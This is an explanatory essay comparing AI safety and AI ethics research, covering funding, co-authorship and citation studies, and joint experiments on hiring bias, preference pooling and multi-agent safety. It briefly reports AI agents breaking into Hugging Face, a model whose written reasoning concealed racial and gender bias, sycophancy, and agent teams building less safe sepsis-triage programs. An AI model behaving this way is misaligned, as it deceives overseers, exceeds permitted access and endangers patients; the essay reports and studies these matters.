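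Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of the companies being scrutinized. Her example is Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025 and helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Her argument overstates past dependence, since most of Coefficient's money came from the fortune Moskovitz made at Facebook, but it describes where the field is heading much better. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting personally. If the stake will pay for grants, however, the size of those grants still depends on Anthropic's success.

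Safety researchers have already been through one such collapse. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that the Future Fund, backed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave safety projects about $32 million in six months of 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and some recipients had to return money. Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud. Nobody has accused Anthropic of anything similar, but an ordinary fall in its share price could also leave organisations unable to pay staff they had hired expecting a boom.

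Some of the new money may help social-good projects. Coefficient has raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health and poverty programmes, to $1 billion. GiveDirectly, which helped Togo choose recipients from phone records, is arranging a larger supply of phones to prepare for more donations. It offers them to poor households for about $15, usually deducted from the first payment. In Togo, where half of rural adults had no phone, supplying phones might have helped more people than improving the algorithm.

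### Governments change the subject

Public money depends on politics, and in the United States the political risk has fallen most directly on fairness research. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American university research, said it was ending grants that didn't fit its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. Grawert (2026), in *The Cost of the Trump Administration’s Attacks on Research Funding*, argues that the wider cuts, which went far beyond AI, have destabilised American science and could set technology and health care back decades. Researchers who measure how a product treats Black women are still more exposed than most, because their grant applications can hardly avoid mentioning race and sex.

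President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It does not restrict what researchers may study. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and lists unconscious bias and intersectionality among its concepts. The tests in *Gender Shades* are based on intersectionality, the study of how characteristics such as race and sex combine. The White House budget office issued instructions in December, and agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

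A company that sells to the government now has a reason to avoid the vocabulary of fairness research, but it may still need the methods. Using paired applications, Gao and colleagues found that nine of thirteen newer models favoured applicants with Black-sounding names. A supporter of the order would consider this the kind of bias it should stop, and would need the same method to detect it.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a similar emphasis on national security and a new emphasis on helping industry.

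These changes hurt the two fields unequally, though neither government had to dispute any research findings to make them. Both fields lost an official label, but much of safety research fits under "security" with little alteration, since an institute that works on preventing cyberattacks still needs to know what models can do. Research on biased hiring doesn't fit under that label. Safety research on how models might deceive their developers falls somewhere in between, because it bears on security but is less obviously useful to a minister worried about fraud.

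### Have the funders captured the research?

The word "capture" covers several accusations, and the evidence for them varies a lot. The most serious is that funders can suppress or change results. Companies have this power over their staff and sometimes over outsiders. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence from METR's published work. There is much less evidence that foundations suppress or change results. Transformer published a long criticism of the field that Coefficient funds, even though Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

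Foundations have more influence over which questions researchers ask. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) told applicants that the field should prepare for AI systems that might pursue the wrong goals. Some grantmakers go further. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes "active grantmaking", in which the funder writes a plan for a new organisation and then looks for someone to found it. This can fill a gap quickly, but a funder that is wrong about which problem matters may end up with several organisations that share its mistake.

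Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks something like this happened with interpretability, the study of models' internal mechanisms. He blames its popularity on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. But the dataset in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists only about $1 million in interpretability grants, far too little to explain the number of papers. Grants don't seem to have driven the trend, though the dataset has gaps and leaves out salaries. Anthropic's leaders could still have driven it through hiring.

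*EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose* predicts that Anthropic's employees will narrow the field without conspiring, because they share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company. The essay accepts that they disagree about a lot and that government money counteracts this narrowing. There are already counterexamples. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, yet according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the priorities for his grants include speed limits and off-switches for AI, which are unlikely to help the company. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic even though an Anthropic researcher advises it on its methods. That essay still calls for SaferAI to have a public policy on conflicts of interest, which seems right even if the ratings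 are fair.

Ethics researchers face a similar charge. Ford and MacArthur helped fund DAIR in 2021 and are now among Humanity AI's founders, so a researcher who falls out with a few foundations may have trouble finding other funders. Humanity AI's open call is for community-led work on education, labour or culture, and it gives priority to projects that use open models. A researcher who thought an expert audit of a closed model would do more good would have to seek funding elsewhere.

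Corporate money has shaped social-good research too. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their main publications. Applied projects are probably the most exposed to corporate influence, because companies often supply the product and help to test it, as Google did in Sierra Leone and OpenAI did in Nairobi. The OpenAI Foundation's grants are unrestricted, and recipients may choose any company's tools or none. But the foundation, whose grant money comes from OpenAI's shares, is encouraging 163 community groups to explore AI, and a group that decides its clients would be better off without AI may wonder whether it will get another grant next year.

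Safety research looks more vulnerable overall, because one funder is much larger than the rest and more of the field's future money may come from the companies it studies. Coefficient is trying to bring in other donors, and it more than doubled the money it directed from them in 2025. That will spread the risk only if the new donors' wealth doesn't depend on the same few companies. Many Anthropic employees will become free to sell or donate most of their shares next spring, and it will then be possible to check whether any of them give to groups that want Anthropic to stop training larger models.

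## How separate are the two research communities?

People with different employers, funders and conferences probably don't meet often, but they could still write papers together or read one another's work. Two large studies have tried to measure this. Roytburg and Miller examined who writes with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how papers in each field deal with the other field. Both found a wide gap, though part of it comes from how they measured it.

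### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences, including FAccT, AIES and the main conferences on machine learning and language processing. They compiled 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact", and kept any paper that matched at least one. On a hand-labelled test set, the false positive rate was 41% for the safety terms and 56% for the ethics terms. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 remaining papers, keeping those whose main subject was AI safety or AI ethics. Two people checked 120 of the model's classifications; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

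The same lists of terms gave each paper a score:

safety score = safety terms found / all safety and ethics terms found

A paper that scored 1 counted as pure safety, one that scored 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. This rule classified 44.6% of the papers as pure safety, 45.9% as pure ethics and 9.5% as mixed. Authors received a score in the same way, from all their papers together. The rule is crude because the safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", so a paper on biased hiring software could become mixed just by mentioning validation.

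Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection, linking any two who had written a paper together. They measured *homophily*, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of links that join two people in the same category, which was 83.1%. Among links that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% led to another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

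### How they counted the 83%

An overall figure that is higher than both of its parts looks like a mistake. It would be one if the overall figure were an average of the two, but it isn't. Let S be the number of links between two safety researchers, E the number between two ethics researchers, and X the number that cross from one side to the other. Then

overall homophily = (S + E) / (S + E + X)

safety homophily = S / (S + X)

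ethics homophily = E / (E + X)

Overall homophily is higher than the figure for either group because each link between the two communities counts once in the overall figure but counts against both groups in the separate ones. The three published figures match exactly. If there were 100 links between the communities, the group figures would imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so overall homophily would be 491 out of 591, or 83.1%.

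The same arithmetic works only if every link belongs to one of those three kinds, which leaves no place for mixed authors, although they make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller must have counted each of them as either safety or ethics. The crossing links couldn't exist without mixed authors, because a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so the two can never have shared a paper. A network of pure authors alone would have a homophily of 100%, whatever the researchers thought of one another.

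Roytburg and Miller most likely assigned each mixed author to the field that author's score leaned towards. Their paper doesn't give the rule, but they have since published their code, so someone could check. Until then, it is safer not to repeat their statement that four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused" on one field. The figure more likely means that four in five collaborations are between people who lean towards the same field.

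The share of co-authorship links that stay within one side is still high. The published figures imply that it would have been only about 51% if people had chosen co-authors without regard to side. Roytburg and Miller also compared the real network with 1,000 versions in which they kept the links but assigned the labels at random. The real homophily was well above what random labels produced (p < 0.01).

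Random labels are too easy a comparison, however, because the real labels come from the very papers that create the links. Imagine that everyone writes two papers with randomly chosen colleagues, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Nobody in this world prefers their own kind. But two people who wrote a safety paper together each have one safety paper already, and an even chance that their other paper is also about safety. If a second coin toss settles the ties, each has a 75% chance of ending up on the safety side. The chance that they end up on the same side is

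0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

Shuffling the labels would give 50%, so the comparison would show a preference that doesn't exist. The real network is more complicated, and this effect gets weaker as people write more papers. It probably explains some, but not all, of the gap between 51% and 83%.

The 51% figure for mixed authors is evidence that many established researchers have touched on both subjects, but it doesn't show that half of them work in both fields. People who write more papers have more chances to use both vocabularies, and among authors with a single paper, only about 9% were mixed.

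Roytburg and Miller also drew a network of papers, linking any two that shared an author. Overall homophily was lower in this network, at 71.2%, and only 46.5% of the links involving a safety paper were to another safety paper, while the rest were to ethics papers. They attribute the lower homophily to a few people who write on both subjects and so connect whole clusters of papers.

### Chains of co-authors

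Two researchers who have never worked together may share a co-author or be linked by a longer chain of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller calculated how many pairs of researchers a short chain links.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

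A chain of five steps connected 16.9% of the pairs with one researcher from each field. With shuffled field labels, it would have connected 21.5%, so the gap is fairly modest. Within five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to reach a random safety researcher than another ethics researcher. Ethics researchers are scattered, perhaps into small groups that rarely write together, while safety researchers are more tightly connected. The two fields look most separate at three steps, and by seven steps the difference between mixed pairs and the average same-field pair is no longer statistically significant.

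Much of the traffic between the fields passes through a few people. The 1% of authors with the most connections, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. This sounds alarming, but the figure with shuffled labels is 52.9%. Nearly all of that concentration is therefore a feature of the whole co-authorship network, in which a small number of prolific people connect everyone to everyone else. For the top 5% of authors the figures are even closer, 88.1% and 86.4%. (The paper's abstract attributes this result to 5% of *papers*, but the results are for authors.)

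Roytburg and Miller call these connections extremely fragile because the share of paths that run through the top 1% falls to zero once they delete the 100 best-connected authors. It also falls to zero in the shuffled network, so this test can't show that the ties between safety and ethics are especially weak. A more convincing test deleted the 400 best-connected authors, which raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%. This suggests that those authors do a disproportionate share of the work between the two communities.

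The study may also miss some of the most isolated researchers because it covers only conference papers, and many safety researchers outside universities prefer preprints and forum posts. Safety researchers who submit to the same conferences as ethics researchers are probably more likely than average to know some of them.

### How the two fields write about each other

Co-authorship is a demanding test of connection, since people can learn from each other's work without writing together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore looked at the text of the papers. Their ethics collection contains all 1,775 papers that FAccT and AIES published from 2018 to July 2025. Their safety collection contains 1,780 papers and combines their earlier set of peer-reviewed papers with work, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and various individual researchers.

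A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. *Engagement* is how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. A paper gets 1 if it never addresses the other field, 2 if it mentions it in passing, 3 if the other field's positions are a major theme, and 4 if they are the central topic. *Integration* is how far the paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper gets 1 if it stays within its own field's way of thinking, 2 if it includes topics or techniques from both fields without connecting them, 3 if it argues that the concerns are connected, and 4 if it builds a joint method, definition or proposal. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high and the others as low, so combining the two scores gives four *modes of engagement*.

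| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Papers in *radical confrontation* reject the other field's perspective. Those in *compartmentalised coexistence* cover both fields' concerns without discussing where the fields disagree, and those in *critical bridging* address the disagreement while looking for common ground. Together, these three modes included only 163 papers, and the remaining 95.4% were disengaged.

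The public quarrel described earlier rarely appears in these papers. Only 26 ethics papers and six safety papers were confrontational, and some of those make substantial arguments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the example of *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, which is about AI products that don't work. They also had a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, label the position that each of the 163 papers took on particular risks and remedies. According to its labels, the papers endorsed them in 71% of cases, endorsed them with conditions in 26%, and contested them in only 1.4%. No human checked the labels against an independent reading, but the papers still differ sharply from the open letters of 2023.

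Three quarters of the ethics papers never mention safety research, and 60% of the safety papers never mention ethics research. When safety papers mention ethics, they usually do so only in passing. Among the papers that mention the other field, about 5% on each side are classed as critical bridging. The clearest difference between the fields is in confrontation, which accounts for 5.5% of the ethics papers that mention safety and 0.9% of the safety papers that mention ethics.

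### How far to trust the scores

"Disengagement" is a misleading name for most of that 95.4%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their instructions to the model don't require any refusal. An ethics paper that studies alignment training gets the lowest engagement score unless it also discusses safety researchers' positions. So does a safety paper that measures fairness. A researcher could take half her methods from the other field and still count as disengaged if her paper doesn't discuss the relationship between the two communities.

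The human check on the scores is also weaker than it looks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, made up of all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 random disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

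A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. Where the scores differed, the human raters read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if they found those reasons justified, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Reconsidering is sensible, since a model may notice a passage that a tired reader has missed, but the higher figures reflect how persuasive the model's explanations were as well as how accurate its scores were. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to how far an independent reader would agree with the model.

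Classification errors probably don't threaten the main result, that nearly all papers are disengaged. If the model misclassified 3% of the disengaged papers, moving those 100 or so papers would cut the disengaged share from 95.4% to about 92.5%. Errors on that scale would matter much more for the comparisons between fields, since 100 papers is more than the whole critical bridging group. The least secure finding is that safety papers do more bridging than ethics papers (p = 0.035).

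Unequal sampling is another reason to be cautious about those comparisons. The ethics collection draws on FAccT and AIES, where ethics researchers discuss their field with one another. By Silva's count, 65.8% of ethics papers at ten major conferences appear at general machine-learning and language conferences, and the collection includes none of these. Technical fairness papers at general conferences seem less likely to attack safety research, or to mention it at all, so 1.48% may overstate how confrontational ethics research is as a whole. The safety collection is broader and more mixed. It includes papers from policy institutes interested in ethics, but also *An Improved Robust Fuzzy Algorithm for Unsupervised Learning*, which has no obvious connection to social justice.

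### Shared and separate subjects

Researchers can ignore another field's arguments and still work on the same problems. To find where this happens, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed the risks and remedies studied in each field, including 60 kinds of risk for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories from the combined lists. They counted a subject as shared if papers from one field often received a category from the other field's list.

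Bias in automated decisions is the main subject on the ethics side, with 843 papers. Other subjects found mostly there include facial recognition, the surveillance of workers, environmental inequality, data taken without consent, and the lack of any way to appeal automated decisions. The safety side's distinctive subjects include catastrophic risk, hidden "backdoors" in models, outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signals, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match what they do. Most research tracing the circuits inside a model also belongs to safety alone.

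Several large subjects belong to both, though the fields tend to ask different questions about them.

| Subject | Ethics papers tend to ask | Safety papers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can affected people understand a decision and act on it? | What is happening inside the model, and can anyone monitor or control it? |
| Benchmarks | Do the tests reveal unfair results? | Do the tests reveal poor performance, misuse or uncontrollable abilities? |
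| Governance | Who is liable when a system does harm? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| Human values | How can a system reflect people's differing values? | How can a system learn what people want from their behaviour or feedback? |
| Changing data | Does a fair model stay fair? | Does an accurate model stay accurate? |

The fields confront each other most directly over human values. About 10% of disengaged papers, 25% of bridging papers and 38% of confrontational papers cover training a model to learn what people want. The bridging papers apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should embody. The confrontational papers examine whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target.

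Robustness, a system's ability to cope with unusual or hostile inputs, is by contrast a subject of 20% of disengaged papers but of none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational ones. Most other technical subjects are also less common in papers that engage with the other field. These papers mostly discuss what AI should do and who should govern it, and seldom how to build it. They mention discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers do. They less often offer a method for measuring or reducing it, though this difference is not statistically significant.

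The two fields' writing has grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the typical ethics paper. Their subjects may be converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that the similarity could also come from researchers in both fields now using AI tools that make everyone's prose sound similar.

### Would ordinary specialisation look the same?

Much of the separation these studies found could reflect specialisation rather than hostility. Cardiologists, for example, mostly write papers with other cardiologists, and few of those papers discuss dermatology. Neither study includes the comparison that would settle the question. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with random labels, but no real pair of fields is divided at random. A better comparison would apply the same measure to other pairs, such as computer vision and language processing, or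 fairness and privacy researchers within AI ethics. If those pairs also had about 83% of their links within their own group, the separation between safety and ethics would not be unusual.

Silva's count of 69,290 papers gives some support to the innocent explanation. Silva uses a narrower definition of safety, which leaves out general work on robustness, and finds that the two fields use very different methods. Safety researchers examined a model's inner workings in 37.6% of their papers, compared with 2.2% for ethics researchers. Studies with people appeared in 10.5% of ethics papers and 1.1% of safety papers. A researcher who needs help with a model's internal activations will look for a different co-author from one who needs help interviewing welfare claimants, even if the two admire each other's work.

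The same count makes it harder to blame separate conferences for the divide. The three ethics conferences published only 63 safety papers in six years, but the general conferences published 97.1% of safety papers and about two thirds of ethics papers, so the two groups often attend the same events. Safety also grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook ethics, which had 1,213. Many safety authors must be newcomers, who would have had little time to get to know researchers in another field.

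If the disputes over "Stochastic Parrots" and the pause letter drove people apart, homophily should have risen after 2021 or 2023. Roytburg and Miller have the data to test this, but they combined all six years into one network and did not report homophily by year. They interpret their results as evidence of a social and institutional divide, and like Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, they want more joint work. That interpretation may be correct, but the combined network can't show whether people stopped collaborating or never had a reason to start.

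Specialisation is a weaker reason to ignore the other field's work when both fields study the same thing. A safety researcher working on unsafe exploration by robots loses little by ignoring the literature on welfare fraud. But a safety researcher who studies explanations of a model's behaviour could easily repeat work that ethics researchers have already done, and the reverse is just as likely. Neither study counted citations between the fields within a shared subject. Researchers could do this for papers on interpretability or benchmarks by checking how often each field cites the other's relevant work. If such citations were rare, differences in subject would not explain the lack of citations between the fields.

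## What happens when the two are combined?

Some researchers have already used one field's tools on the other's problems. Their results are a better guide to the value of joint work than general calls for it.

### Editing bias out of a model

Safety researchers have developed ways to find a concept inside a model and change it, and fairness researchers have long tested employers with paired applications. Karvonen and Marks (2025) combined these methods in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They found that instructions not to discriminate stop working once a prompt describes a real company. In Mistral Small 24B, adding details about Meta raised the gap in interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its written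 reasoning never mentioned either, so reading its explanations would not have revealed the bias.

Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the models' internal activity. For each layer, they averaged the model's lists of numbers over invented texts about white people and over matching texts about Black people, then took the difference. This gives a direction, u, and a list's position along u is roughly the model's reading of the person's race. The edit moves every reading to b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

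new v = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of numbers and v·u is its position along u. If the two groups' average positions were 6 and 2, the edit would move every candidate to 4 and leave the rest of the list unchanged. The team did the same for gender.

In the four edited open models, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The edit worked even when the only hint of race in a CV was an alumni group at a historically Black college. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

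The effect held with more realistic prompts, but the prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and no employer used the edited models. The edit also requires access to a model's internals, so an employer using a closed model would have to ask the developer to make the edit.

A similar experiment in medicine went worse. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, each ideally representing one concept. In two small Gemma models, they found a feature that responded to "African American" but also to cocaine use and incarceration. When they strengthened it, the share of patients predicted to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other.

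The bias was easy to reduce only in a simple task. When asked to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time. Telling it to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and switching off the feature lowered it to 46%. But when the models had to judge a patient's risk from real hospital notes, or decide whether to give pain relief, switching off the race features barely changed the answers. Telling the models to ignore race worked better, reducing the gap in four of five tests, though it overcorrected on cocaine abuse.

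That is the opposite of the hiring result. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in real notes the model's representation of race overlaps with medical facts, so one can't be removed without the other. The two studies used different models and tools, so the difference may not come from medicine. Interpretability looks more dependable for finding bias than for removing it. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that tests of a model's behaviour often understate the distinctions the model makes internally.

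### When alignment training changes who gets hired

Alignment training, a technique from AI safety research, can also increase hiring bias, a problem studied in AI research for social good. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten models before and after alignment training, using invented candidates for 177 occupations. The training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396% and of Black candidates by 413%, and it increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. Across all the trained models, disabled candidates did 6% worse than otherwise identical ones. The penalty from human employers is much larger, with disabled applicants receiving 41% fewer positive responses.

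The large percentages are a little misleading because the models hardly responded to anything about a candidate before training, and training also raised the weight they put on qualifications by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, race and gender became somewhat more important and disability became less important. The penalty is still real, and Wang and colleagues found a possible cause in the one model family whose training data are fully open. In the safety portion of those data, text defending disabled people's equal standing was 34% rarer than similar text about gender and 40% rarer than text about race.

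### Whose preferences does a model learn?

Chatbot developers usually train the model on many people's pooled comparisons of answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, this method ranks answers by the Borda count, the voting rule that the food charity's algorithm used. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that the rule hides sharp disagreement, and that adding near-copies of an answer can change which answer wins.

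Suppose a user's parent dislikes her partner, and she asks what to do. Answer A is to decide for herself, B is to talk with the parent, and C is to obey. In each of two imaginary towns, three groups of equal size rank the answers from best to worst.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town X | A, B, C | C, B, A | B, A, C |
| Town Y | B, A, C | B, C, A | A, C, B |

With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 3 points, B gets 4 and C gets 2 in both towns, so the model learns to give answer B. Nobody in Town X would mind very much, since B is everyone's first or second choice, but a third of the people in Town Y rank it last.

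The developer can't learn this from the pooled data. In both towns, two thirds of people prefer B to A, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer A to C. A better way of counting the same comparisons wouldn't help, because the developer would need to know who made each one.

Pooling can also overrule a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. With two points for each first place and one for each second, red gets 7 points and blue gets 6, so training favours red. The paper proposes a different voting rule, the maximal lottery, which would choose blue here but would still choose B in both towns.

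*Pluralistic alignment* means trying to make models reflect such disagreements. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three versions. In Town Y, an *Overton* model would give the range of reasonable answers in a single reply. A *steerable* model would give answer A if asked to reply from group 3's point of view. A *distributional* model would give answer B about two thirds of the time and answer A the rest. Collective Constitutional AI instead looked for statements that both of its groups supported.

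*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tested steerable training on 52 combinations of model and demographic group, using tens of thousands of preferences derived from survey respondents. In nearly every combination, a model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers fitted the group's views better than the same model given a one-line label naming the group. The study also measured a side effect that safety researchers worry about, *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. The training and the label changed it by similar amounts. This is encouraging, but the label was a weak baseline that achieved almost nothing.

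A model that fits a group's views may still serve a person in it badly, because someone in group 3 may agree with group 1. Steerable models also conflict with the work on bias, because a model that guesses a user's group from her name and adjusts its advice relies on the information that Karvonen and Marks tried to neutralise. Developers could avoid some of these problems by letting users choose a perspective.

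### Testing systems in use

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to combine safety testing with the ethics field's interest in context. Their 2023 paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposes evaluating a system at three layers, using misinformation as an example. A *capability* test measures how often the system produces falsehoods. A *human interaction* study measures whether people believe them, which may depend on who the users are and how clearly the product labels its output. A *systemic impact* study tests for effects on society, such as a loss of trust in the news. Their approach draws on safety engineering, where checking each part of a complex machine proved a poor way to judge the whole.

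The clinics in Nairobi show why the layers matter. A test of the model alone would have looked good, but clinicians rarely acted fully on the tool's warnings, and finding that out required watching people use it.

When Weidinger and colleagues collected existing evaluations in October 2023, most tested capabilities, and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. Later work that discusses the framework is easier to find than work that applies it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) explains it to researchers who study disagreement among the people who label training data. The closest practical example may be a public exercise described in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). In autumn 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and the American standards institute NIST invited the public to attack three language models, for instance by getting a meal planner to give harmful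 advice.

NIST wrote its own scenarios for that exercise, so the exercise isn't evidence that anyone had adopted the framework. It may not count as a human interaction study either, since Weidinger and colleagues class such attacks as capability tests unless the researchers study the attacker's experience. The upper layers are also harder to evaluate in practice, because effects on society may take years to appear, while a developer can finish a capability test before release.

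### Why teams of agents behave worse

Social psychologists have found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each person feels less responsible. They call this *diffusion of responsibility*. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also explains why several AI agents working together can act less safely than one agent running the same model.

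In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000, which was impossible. In the test data, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost

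(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from a team's result on one task.

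To find out what had gone wrong, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all the models, the single agent outscored the team by an average of 24 points. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, as one would expect if diffusion of responsibility caused most of it. The evidence from the news recommender was much weaker, and the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in only one model.

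Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most dependable fix was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change anyone's work. Accountability in human organisations also depends on someone having both the duty and the power to act.

The study covers only Claude models, and it treats the single agent's choice as correct. A program can catch every case by treating everybody, so part of the gap may be because teams took the budget more seriously. The experiment did not include patients or doctors, who might have views on the right balance.

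### Two joint institutions

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a professional body meant for both fields. It has given them a place to meet, starting with a conference in Paris in February 2025. Roytburg and Miller addressed their study of co-authorship to its community. Their method could show whether people from different fields who meet there later write papers together, which would be a better sign of success than attendance.

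The Pro-Human AI Coalition is more political. It has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, and its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. It wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its website lists five lines of work: coordinating policy, designing AI systems, working with countries other than the United States and China, testing campaign messages, and creating demand for better products. These are plans, and the coalition will be easier to judge once it has helped to pass a law or build a system.

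### Should the fields merge?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argued for a broad and inclusive idea of safety. They thought a focus on forecasts of existential risk excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons, gives the public a false picture of the field, and can turn people who doubt such forecasts against safety measures they might otherwise support.

Their later proposal, *critical bridging*, is narrower. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to work together on particular problems while being explicit about where they disagree, and they don't ask the communities or their moral outlooks to merge. They suggest five problems:

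- what an evaluation can actually prove
- how one safeguard interferes with another
- how open the most capable models should be
- whether systems that are safe individually stay safe together
- how public authorities can enforce rules on companies that are racing each other

The argument is strongest for safeguards that interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups, and the disability penalty may be another case. If one team works on toxicity and another on bias, each may report success without noticing that it has damaged the other's work. The safety of many systems together is also neglected. Only six of the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined the two fields' concerns dealt with it, so *Aligning AI Teams* addresses a gap.

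Roytburg and Miller go further and write that a truly safe system must be just. Whether that is true depends on what "truly safe" means, because the hypothetical housing agent could follow every instruction perfectly and still turn away subtenants.

One objection to merging the fields is the risk of co-option, in which people invoke the other field's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn can happen. For example, a company might call its research "safe and ethical" after adding one bias score to a long list of security tests. The hiring and hospital studies don't do this, since both measured unequal treatment directly and Ahsan and Wallace published a mostly disappointing result.

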